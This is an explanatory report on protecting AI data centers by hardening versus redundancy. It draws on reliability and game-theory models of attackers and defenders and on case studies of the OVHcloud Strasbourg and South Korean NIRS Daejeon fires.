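# Hardening versus redundancy in protecting critical AI data centers

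## What an AI data center can lose and the ways to protect it

An AI data center is a building, or several buildings close together, full of computers that train AI models and run them for users. The largest cost tens of billions of dollars, cannot be moved, and can burn down or be attacked. Owners can limit the losses in two broad ways. Hardening makes the building more difficult to destroy, while redundancy keeps the work going if the building is lost, mostly through copies and spare capacity elsewhere. Banks, power companies and cloud providers have long faced the same choice, but AI changes it because most of the money in an AI site goes into its chips, which cannot be backed up the way data can.

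### What the building contains

*Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) lists five components of every data center: computers, storage, a network, a power supply and cooling. An ordinary data center, which handles tasks like email and payments, runs mostly on CPUs, the general-purpose processors also found in laptops. An AI data center runs on accelerators, chips specialized for AI arithmetic, such as NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). They are used for training and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers, called model weights, until the model performs well. Inference uses the finished model to answer requests.

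Accelerators that work on one model exchange data constantly, so operators pack them tightly into racks, cabinets about the size of a large refrigerator. A current NVIDIA rack holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Server maker Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes the cooling for that rack at 227 kilowatts. That is roughly fifty times the 4 to 5 kilowatts that operators still most commonly report for their racks, according to *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026). Fans cannot remove that much heat, so operators pump liquid through metal plates on the chips. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that one such rack gives off as much heat as 30 gas boilers and can weigh more than a pick-up truck. Moving AI computers into an old bunker or mine therefore also means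 installing the power, cooling and floors they need.

AI sites are also far larger. Only 24 percent of the facilities in the Uptime Institute (2026) survey have 30 megawatts or more of computing equipment, double the share in 2023. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the biggest AI site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego draws about 800 on average. Microsoft plans a site in Wisconsin more than twice the size of New Carlisle's. Sites this large are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* points out that satellite images are enough to find them and that thousands of people from many firms take part in building them.

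### Four kinds of loss

A fire or strike that destroys an AI data center destroys four things, which differ greatly in how easily the owner can recover them.

Data and model weights are files, so they can be protected by keeping copies at another site. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion weights, which take up two terabytes at two bytes each. That fits on one hard drive, and a network link of ten gigabits per second can send it to another continent in under half an hour. A model with ten times as many weights would take about four and a half hours. Customer data costs more to protect because it changes all day and must be copied continuously, but the cost is still small compared with the price of the machines.

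The copy does have to exist beforehand. After the Iranian drone strikes of March 2026, Amazon could not restore data that customers had kept only at two of its damaged Gulf sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Each extra copy is also one more thing to guard because, as Lee warns, thieves who obtain a model's weights can reproduce the model cheaply.

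Users notice the loss of the service first. To restore the service, the owner needs the weights at a surviving site and enough free accelerators there to run them. Moving work from a lost site to a surviving one is called failover. Distance is not a major obstacle for most AI services, because a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to cross the 10,000 kilometers from Texas to Tokyo, while a model needs around ten seconds to write a thousand words, according to Epoch AI. Driverless cars and video games need faster responses. Finding enough free accelerators is harder than covering the distance. Suppose a company runs five equal sites at 90 percent of capacity. If one is lost, the other four can carry only about 89 percent of the demand, even at full capacity.

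During a training run, the software periodically saves a checkpoint, a record of the weights and anything else needed to resume. Copying checkpoints to another site every hour limits the loss in a disaster to about an hour of computation, whereas an owner who kept them all in the same building would lose the entire run, perhaps months of work. Either way, the run cannot continue until the owner finds another large block of accelerators with fast connections between them, and few exist.

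Computing capacity consists of the accelerators and the power and cooling that keep them running. It can't be copied, so an owner who wants a spare has to buy a second set at full price. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* summarizes a later model that estimated an up-front cost of $38 billion for a typical one-gigawatt site. Even if these estimates are far off, a second site would still cost vastly more than a hard drive for backups.

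Replacing a data center takes time as well as money. Among the sites Epoch AI had tracked by November 2025, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. Replacement time, the months an owner needs to restore lost capacity, can be shorter if the land, permits and grid connection survive. It can be much longer if chips are scarce or sanctions block access to them, as with the Russian company Yandex after Ukraine's strikes of October 2026.

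### Five ways to protect a site

Mentges, Halekotte and colleagues (2023), in *A resilience glossary shaped by context*, explain the field's vocabulary with the example of a building site where bricks sometimes fall on workers. The manager can hand out helmets, which make injuries less severe. The manager can also accept that some injuries will happen and keep a doctor on site so that workers recover quickly. In this report's terms, the helmet is hardening and the doctor is part of operating procedures.

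Hardening makes the facility itself more likely to survive, through strong or buried construction, separation of its parts, and physical barriers. Active defense, mainly air defense, stops an attack before it reaches the building. It is a separate category because a thick wall works at all hours without a crew, whereas air defense needs people, warning and ammunition, and usually belongs to a government rather than to the building's owner.

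Redundancy means having more copies or more capacity than normal work needs. Dispersal means spreading existing capacity over several places, which limits how much a single loss can take but adds no capacity. Suppose a company's work needs 100,000 accelerators. If it spreads exactly that many evenly over five sites and loses one site, it has 80,000 left and must cut back. If it builds a sixth site of 20,000, it can lose any one site and continue all its work, but it has to buy 20 percent more hardware.

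Operating procedures are the rehearsed steps for surviving a loss: making backups, failing over, deciding what to restore first, and running a reduced service in the meantime. They cost little, and without them the other measures often work less well than expected. In Donnellan and colleagues' survey, 89 percent of the operators who had suffered a damaging outage thought better management, processes or configuration would have prevented it.

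### Engineers' shorthand and what it assumes

Engineers describe redundancy in terms of N, the number of units the load requires. If a building needs four generators, an N+1 design has five, so any one can fail or go in for repair. A 2N design has eight, arranged as two complete sets. For power equipment, 44 percent of the operators in the same survey most commonly use 2N, and another 40 percent most commonly use N+1.

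Hardly anyone could afford to treat whole AI sites this way. By the later of the two estimates above, a company whose work fills four one-gigawatt sites would pay about $38 billion for a fifth site, or about $152 billion for four more.

Two further measures describe how well a plan works. The recovery point is the moment of the last usable copy, and any work done after it is lost for good. The recovery time is how long the interruption lasts. A shop that backs up its orders at midnight, burns down at three in the afternoon and reopens two days later has lost fifteen hours of orders and two days of trade. Planners set a target for each measure. At an AI site, the two can differ widely.

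| What the site held | Recovery point | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| Data and model weights | The last copy to leave the site; for a finished model, nothing is lost | The time to copy the files back, from minutes to days |
| Running service | Requests in progress | Minutes if free accelerators stand ready elsewhere; otherwise a reduced service until they do |
| Training run | The last checkpoint to leave the site | Until the owner finds a comparable block of accelerators |
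| Computing capacity | None, since no copy exists | The full replacement time |

More frequent copying improves the middle column and does nothing at all for the last row.

N+1 and 2N also assume that units fail independently. If two power systems are each down 1 percent of the time and fail independently, both are down together 0.01 percent of the time (0.01 × 0.01). If a shared cause, such as a flood, also disables both 0.5 percent of the time, the chance of losing both rises to about 0.51 percent, roughly fifty times as high. Adding a third system would cut the chance of all of them failing independently to 0.0001 percent, but the flood would still disable all three 0.5 percent of the time.

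Correlated loss is the loss of several units or sites to the same cause. Mentges and colleagues recommend diversity against it, for example buying components from more than one manufacturer, so that one defect cannot disable every spare. Cloud companies divide their service into regions, and each region into availability zones, which are separately powered groups of buildings. A customer who keeps copies in two zones can expect to survive a power failure or a fire in one of them. This arrangement protects less well in war. A fire in one building does not make a fire in another city more likely, but a government that has struck one data center may well strike another, and it can choose the site that holds the backup.

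### From equipment faults to missiles

Equipment faults are the mildest cause of loss and also the most frequent. Power problems caused 56 percent of the most recent damaging outages that Donnellan and colleagues recorded. N+1 and 2N redundancy are designed for equipment faults and protect against them well as long as someone maintains and tests the spares.

Fire can destroy a room or a whole building, along with every spare inside it. The main hardening measure against fire is separation, through fire-resistant walls and distance between buildings, and a copy of the data at another site preserves it if separation fails. Sabotage is harder to plan for because the saboteur may have a pass. Fences and guards protect against strangers, but the owner also needs backups that no single employee can reach to protect against insiders.

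Drone and missile attacks come from outside the site, usually from a state. Data center designers have mostly planned for weather, burglary and breakdown, so protecting against drones means adding barriers or relying on active defense. Drones are also cheap enough that one campaign can reach several sites. Missiles carry much heavier warheads. Active defense may intercept them, and deep burial may protect against those that get through, but both are expensive, and most companies cannot provide active defense themselves. Dispersal limits what a single hit can destroy, though it stops neither weapon.

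Hardening therefore always protects against a particular threat. Mentges and colleagues make this point about protection in general. They write that protective measures mostly address a specific danger that planners have identified, while the capacity to absorb a loss, which includes redundancy, helps whatever the danger is. A wall that stops a drone may not stop a missile, but a spare site in another country is useful after a drone strike, a missile strike or a fire, provided that the same enemy cannot reach both sites.

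A distant copy is nearly all the protection that data and weights need, since it costs almost nothing and covers every cause in the range. Owners face a harder choice over computing capacity. If hardening adds 10 percent to the price of a $38 billion site, it costs $3.8 billion, a tenth of the price of a spare, but it may fail against a heavier weapon than the designers expected. The spare can be used in the meantime for research or other work that the owner is willing to drop in an emergency, though it stops being a spare once customers depend on it daily. Owners and governments therefore have to decide how to divide their spending between helping a site survive and preparing to do without it.

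## What mathematical models say about protecting few sites or building many

Military planners faced this choice long before AI data centers existed. Around 1960, American commanders relied on shortwave radio and AT&T's national telephone network, and a nuclear attack would probably have disabled both. Paul Baran studied the problem as an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute set up by the US Air Force. In *The Beginnings of Packet Switching*, Baran (2002) recalled computer simulations in which collateral damage alone from an attack on American nuclear forces knocked out long-distance telephone service. Most telephone buildings survived, but the service failed because it depended on a few switching centers.

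One remedy was to strengthen the switching centers. In the 1960s AT&T and the military built a separate voice network with hardened exchanges connected in a grid. Baran assumed instead that nobody could guarantee the survival of any single building. He looked for a design in which no building mattered more than the others, so that an enemy would have to destroy nearly all of them to shut the network down.

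### Baran's simulated attacks

*On Distributed Communications* (Baran, 1964) modeled a network as a square grid of 324 stations, 18 on each side. In each run, a computer destroyed stations at random. Baran varied the chance of destroying each station from zero to 100 percent and counted the survivors in the largest connected group. He excluded smaller groups because they could not act with the rest.

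Baran argued that random destruction was about the worst an enemy could do to a network laid out as a grid, because no station was more important than another. A raid meant to cut the network in two would need hundreds of weapons and would fail if its planners had misjudged the links.

Baran's redundancy level compares the number of links in a network with the smallest number that could connect every station. A network at level 1 has only that minimum, so one broken link splits it. A network at level 2 has twice as many links and looks like a fishnet. Networks at the lowest levels fell apart under light attack. Baran (1965) told RAND's trustees in *A Briefing on the Distributed Adaptive Message-Block Network* that at level 3 or 4, a station that survived the attack had a very good chance of reaching all the other survivors, even with perhaps half of the stations gone. Further links added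 little. Baran later estimated that level 1.5 would be more than enough against ordinary breakdowns, so preparing for an attack roughly doubled the number of links.

At level 3, Baran added links between stations, not three copies of everything. The extra links kept the surviving stations in touch but could not bring back any that the attack had destroyed. The "best possible line" on his graph shows this limit. If an attack destroys half of the stations, at most half can still communicate, however many links they have. Similarly, good connections between an AI company's data centers let files and users' requests reach the surviving sites, and they cost little compared with the data centers themselves.

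The result also assumes that the network can find any route that still exists. Baran compared this with the more common practice of choosing three separate routes between each pair of stations in advance. With preselected routes, performance dropped markedly when stations or links were even slightly unreliable, although plenty of other routes remained open. He therefore designed stations that used passing traffic to track which routes were working. When his colleague Sharla Boehm simulated the sudden loss of half the network, the other half was routing traffic effectively again in less than a second of simulated time. Failover between data centers has the same problem, because a company that can move its work only to one destination, chosen years earlier, may find that destination gone too.

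Baran's approach was attractive because it allowed builders to use many cheap links. As long as all the stations were working, the links could be out of order about half the time with little effect on the network. An owner of AI data centers can do the same with cables but not with buildings full of accelerators.

### Dividing one budget between more sites and stronger ones

Baran did not make his defender choose between adding stations and strengthening them. Gregory Levitin, of the Israel Electric Corporation, and Kjell Hausken, of the University of Stavanger, built a model around that choice. In the version that Levitin and Hausken (2008), in *Protection vs. redundancy in homogeneous parallel systems*, presented, the defender divides a fixed budget between extra sites and protection for each site. The attacker spreads its effort evenly over all the sites, or over some of them. An attack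 destroys a site with probability

v = T^m / (T^m + t^m)

where T is the effort the attacker puts into that site, t is the protection the defender has given it, and m is the intensity of the contest. Intensity means how far an advantage in resources decides the outcome. If m is 0, the chance is 50 percent whatever either side spends. If m is 1, an attacker with twice the defender's resources wins two times in three. If m is 2, the same attacker wins four times in five, and at very high values the stronger side practically always wins.

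In an example with invented numbers, the defender and the attacker each have a budget of 12, and m is 1. Each site costs 2 to build, and the defender splits the remaining money evenly to protect the sites. The attacker also spreads its budget evenly across them. With one site, the defender has 10 left for protection, so v is 12/(12 + 10), or 0.55. With three sites, building takes 6 and each site gets protection of 2 against an attack of 4, so v is 4/(4 + 2), or 0.67. Each extra site weakens the others because it uses money that would have protected them.

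| Sites | Protection per site | Attack per site | Chance of losing a given site (v) | Chance of losing every site | Expected surviving capacity, if each site adds one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.71 |

The best number of sites depends on what they hold. If an owner keeps a full copy of the model weights at every site, the weights are lost only if the attacker destroys every site. If the losses are independent, the chance of that is v raised to the power of the number of sites. This chance is lowest with three sites, at 0.30, and rises to 0.46 with five because the protection is spread so thinly.

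If the owner divides a fixed stock of accelerators equally among the sites, which is pure dispersal, the expected share lost is v. One strong site is then best on average, with an expected loss of 55 percent of the chips, against 67 percent for three sites. If each site instead comes with its own chips, expected surviving capacity peaks at three or four sites. But the price of 2 per site then has to cover the chips as well as the building, and chips are most of the cost of an AI data center.

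Dispersal's poor result does not depend on these particular numbers. *Efficiency of Even Separation of Parallel Elements with Variable Contest Intensity* (Hausken and Levitin, 2008) examines the division of a fixed system into equal parts. If every part counts and the intensity of the contest stays the same, dividing the system does not reduce the expected damage, even when it costs nothing. The attacker and the defender must both spread their effort over the same number of places, so the ratio between them at each place is unchanged. In the example, v would be 0.5 for any number of sites if sites were free.

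The average share of chips that survives does not show how likely an owner is to keep enough of them, which may matter a great deal. With one site, the owner has a 45 percent chance of keeping all the chips and a 55 percent chance of losing them all. Spreading the same chips over three sites lowers the chance of total loss to 30 percent, but it also lowers the chance of keeping everything to about 4 percent. If the owner can run its essential services on a third of the chips, three sites are clearly better, because they preserve at least that many 70 percent of the time. If it needs two thirds, the single strong site is better, because it preserves enough chips 45 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for three sites. A training run that needs one large block of connected chips is closer to the second case.

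Hausken and Levitin also drop the assumption that dispersal leaves the intensity unchanged. Small, scattered buildings may leave more to chance than one large one, which would lower m, and lower intensity helps the weaker side. Suppose the attacker has 3 units of resources and the defender 2. Cutting m from 2 to 1 reduces the chance of losing a given site from 69 to 60 percent. By their formula, the defender could spend up to a third of its budget on separating the sites before the gain disappeared. If the defender has 3 units and the attacker 2, the same change raises the chance of losing a site from 31 to 40 percent, so a stronger defender should not disperse. Most companies would be much weaker than a state that attacked them, so dispersal may help them after all, but only if it does leave more to chance.

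### How much the answer depends on the assumptions

Defenders rarely know how strong the attacker is. In the example, three sites remain the best number whether the attacker has half the effort or twice the effort, but the chance of losing every copy rises from about 13 percent in the first case to 51 percent in the second. An owner who is wrong about the attacker's strength can therefore choose the right number of sites and still badly misjudge the danger.

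The price of a site matters more. If each site costs 1 instead of 2, seven sites are best, and the chance of losing every copy drops to 9 percent. If each costs 4, two sites are best, and the chance is 56 percent, hardly better than the 60 percent for a single site. This helps explain why Baran, who was buying cheap links, wanted many of them. The best number of sites for avoiding the loss of every copy also depends on intensity. It is two when m is 2 and four when m is 0.5.

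A defender should also expect the attacker to choose where to concentrate. In the example, an attacker trying to destroy as many sites as possible does best by spreading its effort across the sites. A weaker attacker, with effort of 3 against three sites and m at 2, destroys an average of 0.72 sites if it attacks two of them and 0.60 if it attacks all three. An attacker who wants to destroy every copy of a file must attack every site.

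The most fragile assumption is that sites are lost independently. Baran (1962) pointed out in *On Distributed Communications Networks* that a steady increase in spare parts can bring an exponential gain in survival, but only if whatever destroys one part is statistically independent of whatever destroys the next. Correlated losses change the table's figures a good deal. With three sites, a 20 percent chance that one shared cause takes them all out raises the chance of losing every copy from 30 to 44 percent.

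Sites can also fail because other sites have failed. *On Hardening Problems in Critical Infrastructure Systems* (Banerjee, Basu and Sen, 2018) models power and communication networks that depend on each other. In one small example with seven components, the failure of two brings down all seven within three steps. If the operator can harden only one component, hardening the right power component keeps five of the seven working, while hardening either of the other two power components keeps only two working. The value of hardening a building therefore depends partly on what else stops when the building does. A company that runs logins for all its data centers from one site should count the loss of that site as a failure at every data center.

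Extra copies also give a thief more places to try. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a discussion of contest models in engineering, criticizes the usual assumption that the outcome at one site does not affect the others, because a defender of a computer network may have to secure every entry point while the attacker needs only one. The same applies to model weights, since a thief needs to steal only one copy. If the values of v in the table were a thief's chances of getting into a site, the thief would get in 55 percent of the time with one site, and into at least one site 96 percent of the time with three. Three sites, the best choice against destruction, are therefore a bad choice against theft unless the owner encrypts the spare copies and keeps the keys elsewhere.

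Accidents also complicate the choice. In *Redundancy vs. Protection in Defending Parallel Systems Against Unintentional and Intentional Impacts*, Levitin and Hausken extended their model to owners who face both accidents and attacks. They distinguished protection that works against both from protection that works against only one, such as a blast wall.

Very little of this has a firm basis in observed attacks. Hausken, Welburn and Zhuang (2025), in *Reviewing Game Theory and Risk and Reliability in Infrastructures and Networks*, found that earlier reviews had given limited attention to cascading failures, and called testing the models against real data an ongoing challenge. Nobody has measured m for a data center. The models can show whether a change in price or threat favors protecting few sites or building many, but they can't reliably give an owner an exact number of sites.

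### When the attacker can choose another target

Levitin and Hausken assume that all sites are alike and equally protected. Real owners have large and small sites and usually protect some better than others, and a capable enemy can take these differences into account.

*Methodology for identifying near-optimal interdiction strategies for a power transmission system* (Bier, Gratz and colleagues, 2007) presents a way to estimate the damage from deliberate attacks on an electricity grid, where power shifts to other lines after each loss. According to *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience* (Bier and Gutfraind, 2019), that work found that hardening even a significant percentage of the grid may not dramatically reduce the supply that an intelligent attacker can cut off. The attacker turns to the parts that the operator has not hardened.

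*SPARC* (2026) models how the loss of electrical substations affects the facilities that depend on them. It proves that hardening only substations outside the most damaging attack the enemy can carry out does not reduce the loss, because the enemy can still carry out that attack. Hardening a substation that is part of the attack may also reduce the loss only slightly, if the enemy has another attack that is nearly as damaging.

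Bier and Gutfraind turned this observation into a measure they call defensibility: how much of a system's value a given investment in defense saves. Written out, it is

D = (V(a, b) − V(a, 0)) / U

where U is the value of the whole system, V is the value left after an attack, a is the number of sites the enemy attacks and b is the number the defender protects. To keep things simple, they assume that protection always works and that an attack on an unprotected site always destroys it. The enemy sees which sites have protection and attacks the most valuable of the rest.

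They applied it to estimates of the yearly property losses that terrorism might cause in ten American urban areas. The total is $719 million, of which New York accounts for $413 million and Chicago, the next highest, for $115 million. If the defender protects nothing, one attack on New York leaves $306 million. If the defender protects only New York, the attacker hits Chicago instead, leaving $604 million. Protecting New York therefore saves $298 million, a defensibility of 0.41.

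A hypothetical system used for comparison has ten targets of similar value, from 719 down to 413. Protecting the most valuable one only moves the attacker from a target worth 719 to one worth 712. If the defender protects the top five, the attacker can still destroy a target worth 655, so the loss falls by only 9 percent. Averaged over every level of defense, defensibility was 53 percent for the ten urban areas and about 2.5 percent for the ten similar targets.

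An owner with a single gigawatt campus and a handful of small sites is in something like New York's position. Hardening the campus makes sense, at least until the next site becomes the more attractive target. An owner with six equally large campuses gains very little from hardening one or two, and must either harden nearly all of them or prepare to lose one. Baran aimed for this second situation. His stations were all alike, so hardening a few would have been close to useless, but an attacker would also have gained almost nothing by singling any of them out.

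Bier and Gutfraind found a much smaller gap between the two systems for accidents, which are not aimed at the most valuable target. Against random damage, average defensibility fell below 9 percent for the unequal urban areas and rose to 5.9 percent for the ten similar targets. Hardening a single giant campus is thus easier to justify as protection against attack than against fire. However, the calculation counts only protection for chosen sites, so it does not cover a fire code that applies to every building.

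The defender may also be wrong about what the enemy wants. In another of their examples, the defender ranks ten airports by number of departures and protects Chicago's O'Hare, while the attacker ranks them by city population and picks Los Angeles. The defender gains nothing from protecting O'Hare and benefits only after protecting a second airport. Average defensibility drops from 11 to 5 percent. An enemy might likewise prefer to attack a data center that serves a government or has a famous name, rather than a larger one full of training hardware.

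Where defensibility is low, Bier and Gutfraind recommend looking beyond the sites to deterrence, for deliberate threats, and to effective emergency response. They also cite earlier work in which protecting many targets at once, as border security does, sometimes did better than hardening each of them. Air defense over a whole region has the same advantage, because an attacker cannot avoid it by switching to a nearby building. For systems still being designed, Bier and Gutfraind suggest allowing for cheap upgrades later, as with warships that have room for new defenses. A data center's owner could leave space around it for barriers and build them only if the threat grows.

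### Combining the strategies

A defender can combine hardening with redundancy. In *Synergistic Security for the Industrial Internet of Things* (2018), Laszka, Abbas and colleagues modeled cyberattacks on systems of sensors, controllers and computers, such as those that run a city's water supply. Their defender can add redundant components, use different makes of component, or harden a make so that attackers are less likely to find a flaw in it. In tests on a water system and a transportation system, combining the three measures lowered the risk for the same money.

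Redundancy without variety adds almost no protection in this model, because a flaw in one make usually exposes every copy of it. Suppose an attacker has a 20 percent chance of finding a flaw in any given make. Two identical controllers are no safer than one. If the controllers are of different makes and the attacker needs both, the chance falls to 4 percent. If the attacker needs only half of them, which is the rule Laszka and colleagues use for attackers who do not mind being noticed, adding the second controller raises the chance to 36 percent. Whether a spare helps therefore depends on how the system behaves when an attacker controls one of its parts.

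These results concern software, where hardening a program protects every copy, so in the model the defender pays for hardening once per make. A data center owner has to pay for walls at each site, so the choice is closer to the trade-off in Levitin and Hausken's table. The point about variety also applies to data centers. If two of them use the same control software and the same administrator accounts, one intruder may be able to shut down both, even if they are on different continents and have strong walls.

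## Fires in Strasbourg and Daejeon

Accidental fires show how hardening and redundancy perform when no attacker is choosing the target or going after the backup. In March 2021 the French cloud company OVHcloud (OVH) lost two of its four working buildings in Strasbourg to a fire and its aftermath. In September 2025 another fire crippled a data center in Daejeon that ran hundreds of systems for the South Korean government. Both fires began in the batteries and electrical equipment that keep servers running when the grid fails.

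Such power equipment caused more than half of the damaging outages in Donnellan and colleagues' survey, so outside a war zone a power fault is much more likely than an attack to cause a serious outage. The survey doesn't count destroyed buildings, so it can't show how often power faults lead to losses like these.

### How the Strasbourg fire spread

The fullest account of the Strasbourg fire is *Rapport d'enquête sur l'incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022) by BEA-RI, the French bureau that investigates industrial accidents. An alarm went off at 00:35 on March 10, and two minutes later a guard found thick black smoke on the ground floor of building SBG2. Firefighters arrived at 00:59, and by about 02:00 all six levels were burning. The fire destroyed SBG2 and four of the twelve rooms in the neighboring SBG1, but injured nobody. The site was tiny by AI standards. DatacenterDynamics'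 *Learning OVHcloud data center fire* describes SBG2 as a two-megawatt building with room for 30,000 servers.

The fire started almost simultaneously in a room of lead batteries and in the room that held the uninterruptible power supply, which feeds servers from the batteries when the grid fails. BEA-RI could not establish why, but it identified what helped the fire spread. OVH had not installed automatic extinguishers in any of the site's buildings. SBG2 had openings in its walls so that outside air could cool the servers cheaply, and smoke reached detectors on every floor within 15 minutes. The floors were wood, treated to resist fire for an hour. The only hydrant supplied too little water, and a fireboat that could pump far more arrived at about 03:00.

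Redundant power made the fire at OVH's site harder to fight, because firefighters couldn't use much water while the equipment was live. The order to cut the supply went out at 00:58, but the site had two grid connections, generators that started automatically when the grid went down, and batteries that could keep going for about 20 minutes after everything else was off. It had no easily reached switch for all of them. BEA-RI estimates that the site was electrically safe only from about 02:30, when SBG2 was already lost.

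### What stronger construction would have saved

SBG3 and SBG1 both stood next to SBG2, but SBG3 suffered much less from the fire. It had walls built to hold back fire for two hours, and a zone of stairs and corridors separated it from SBG2. SBG1 consisted of shipping containers and had no such protection. The comparison is rough because SBG1 was also smaller and firefighters sprayed water to protect SBG3. Some of SBG3's fire doors also stayed open during the evacuation, which weakened the barrier.

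BEA-RI wanted the electrical equipment connected to the batteries to have the same fire protection as the battery room, because protecting the battery room alone would have contained only one of the two fires. In theory, two-hour fire-rated walls around both rooms would have held until about 02:35, just after firefighters could start using large amounts of water. That might have saved most of the servers upstairs, especially if automatic extinguishers had slowed the fire. BEA-RI doubted that more water on site would have been enough to save SBG2, because the fire grew too fast for anyone to use it in time.

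Walls would not have kept the service running, however, because OVH and the grid operator cut power to all four buildings, including SBG4, which the fire had not touched. BTW Media's *The OVHcloud fire showed that data locality is not disaster separation* reports that SBG3 was back on March 18, but smoke appeared in a battery room in SBG1 the next evening, and OVH shut down SBG1 and SBG4 again. OVH then wrote off SBG1 as well, according to TechRadar's *OVH has had to can a second data centre following fire*. The disruption affected about 65,000 customers and took 3.6 million websites offline at its peak. Most services returned within three to four weeks and the rest by early May.

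Customers could recover faster if they could run their services elsewhere. A French minister told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that the affected state websites, including the public data portal data.gouv.fr, were back within 24 hours. The state had safeguards beyond those its cloud providers offered. According to ITPro's *Investigation underway into cause of OVH data centre fire*, OVH reserved spare servers at two other French sites and put 10,000 more into production. OVH makes its own servers, so it could replace ordinary machines faster than most owners of AI accelerators could replace theirs.

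### Backups that burned with the originals

Whether customers lost data permanently depended on where they had kept their copies. Claims Journal (2021) reported that the free chess site Lichess lost 24 hours of game history, while a public relations agency with its data at another site lost only access to its email, during Paris Fashion Week. Backup was a paid extra for many of OVH's services, and many customers who lost data had not bought it. OVH made its own copies for some managed services, such as email, and these lost no data.

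France Bati Courtage, which runs a franchise network of home renovation brokers, had paid OVH for daily backups. Under the contract, OVH was to replicate them three times in storage "physically isolated" from the company's server. On April 3, more than three weeks after the fire, OVH told the company that the backups had burned too. All the copies had been in the same building as the server, so having three gave no more protection against the fire than having one.

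France Bati Courtage sued OVH for about €6.5 million. The Tribunal de commerce de Lille Métropole's *Jugement du 26 janvier 2023* (2023) rejected OVH's argument that it had sold a "local" backup, because its documents had not described the backup that way. A guide that OVH had submitted recommended keeping at least one copy off site, and OVH had 32 data centers where it could have stored one. The judges also struck out a clause that excused OVH in case of fire, reasoning that a backup is useful only after a disaster. They declined to find the fire protection grossly negligent, because it broke no rule they knew of and nobody had proved that it contributed to the damage. BEA-RI had concluded that the building's design and the missing extinguishers helped the fire spread, but its investigations do not assign legal blame.

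One OVHcloud customer won about €100,000, according to DatacenterDynamics' *OVHcloud ordered to pay 250k to two customers who lost data*. The judges set the loss of its websites at 10 percent of their book value, or €26,472, because the customer had old copies and could get another from a contractor. By their rough estimate, an outdated copy outside the building preserved nine tenths of the websites' value.

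In April 2025 the appeal court in Douai cut that award to €1,800.48, BTW Media reports. It agreed that OVH had broken the contract by failing to preserve the backup and give the customer access to it, but did not fault OVH for keeping the copies close to the server. It also restored the contract's limit on damages, which was at most six months of the customer's fees. Suing was therefore a poor substitute for keeping a copy elsewhere, at least on OVH's standard terms. Another customer, Adomos, which had bought hosting without backup, lost its case in 2022.

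OVH recovered the server that held the backup of another customer, Bluepad, but Blocks and Files reports that engineers restarted the machine with scripts that purge data, deleting the backup. Keeping the backup farther away would not have prevented this, but rehearsing the restart on a test copy might have caught the mistake. A court awarded Bluepad €153,837, and OVH reportedly planned to appeal.

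OVH then spent money on both redundancy and hardening. It announced free backups for all its customers. It also promised automatic extinguishers at sites that lacked them, fire resistance of 120 minutes instead of 60, and separate buildings for batteries at new sites. Firefighters would be able to cut power zone by zone, and Strasbourg got its own 120-cubic-meter water tank. OVH's product pages now distinguish local backups from distant ones, which cost extra.

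### Lithium batteries in Daejeon

The National Information Resources Service (NIRS) runs computer systems for South Korea's ministries. On the evening of September 26, 2025, a fire broke out at its Daejeon headquarters while workers were moving lithium-ion batteries, and it burned for nearly 22 hours. The fire destroyed 384 batteries and 96 systems, according to Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway*. Staff switched off the other 551 systems to prevent further damage. The government later raised its count of affected systems from 647 to 709, of which the fire itself destroyed about one in seven.

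The shutdown came just before the Chuseok holiday. It disrupted postal deliveries, mobile identity cards and the main public services portal, and bereaved families had trouble booking cremations, according to Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*. Government email also stopped, and officials turned to private messaging apps. The national system for reporting infectious diseases went down too.

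Better separation might have contained the damage, since the batteries were close enough to the servers for the fire to consume most of a floor. Lithium battery fires are also harder to fight than fires in lead batteries like Strasbourg's, because a failing lithium cell heats itself. BEA-RI recommends drenching lithium fires with water, which cools the batteries as well as putting out the flames. Gas does less damage to nearby electronics but is better suited to fires outside the cells. An owner who keeps lithium batteries in a separate building, or at least behind a strong fire wall, can use plenty of water without soaking the servers. BEA-RI noted that data centers were increasingly turning to lithium, which makes this separation more important.

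A wall would also have protected the files in G-Drive, the cloud storage that officials used for their work, but a copy would have protected them whatever the cause of the damage. G-Drive held 858 terabytes and had no backup, according to Tom's Hardware's *South Korean government learns the importance of backups the hard way*. One copy would fit on 43 hard drives of 20 terabytes each. The first copy would have taken about eight days over a ten-gigabit link, and after that NIRS would have needed to send only the changes. Neither fire caused another loss this large that could have been prevented for so little money.

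### Data without machines to run it

The other 95 destroyed systems had data backups, according to Tom's Hardware. The government still needed 95 days to restore everything because it lacked standby machines. None of the 96 systems had a disaster recovery system, meaning a second set of servers ready to take over, and only 4.3 percent of the servers at Daejeon did, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*. The figures came from the office of the lawmaker Yoon Kunyoung, whose data also cast doubt on official statements that NIRS backed up most systems every day. Some of the 95 backups may therefore have been old. The government had been preparing a backup center in the city of Gongju, but it was not in operation when the fire broke out.

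Three days after the fire, the government estimated that it would need up to a month to recover the destroyed systems (Lee, 2025, *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*). Asia Business Daily followed the official count of restored systems in *238 Systems Restored After NIRA Fire*, *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored* and *Restoration Rate of Government Network Systems Reaches 67.8%*.

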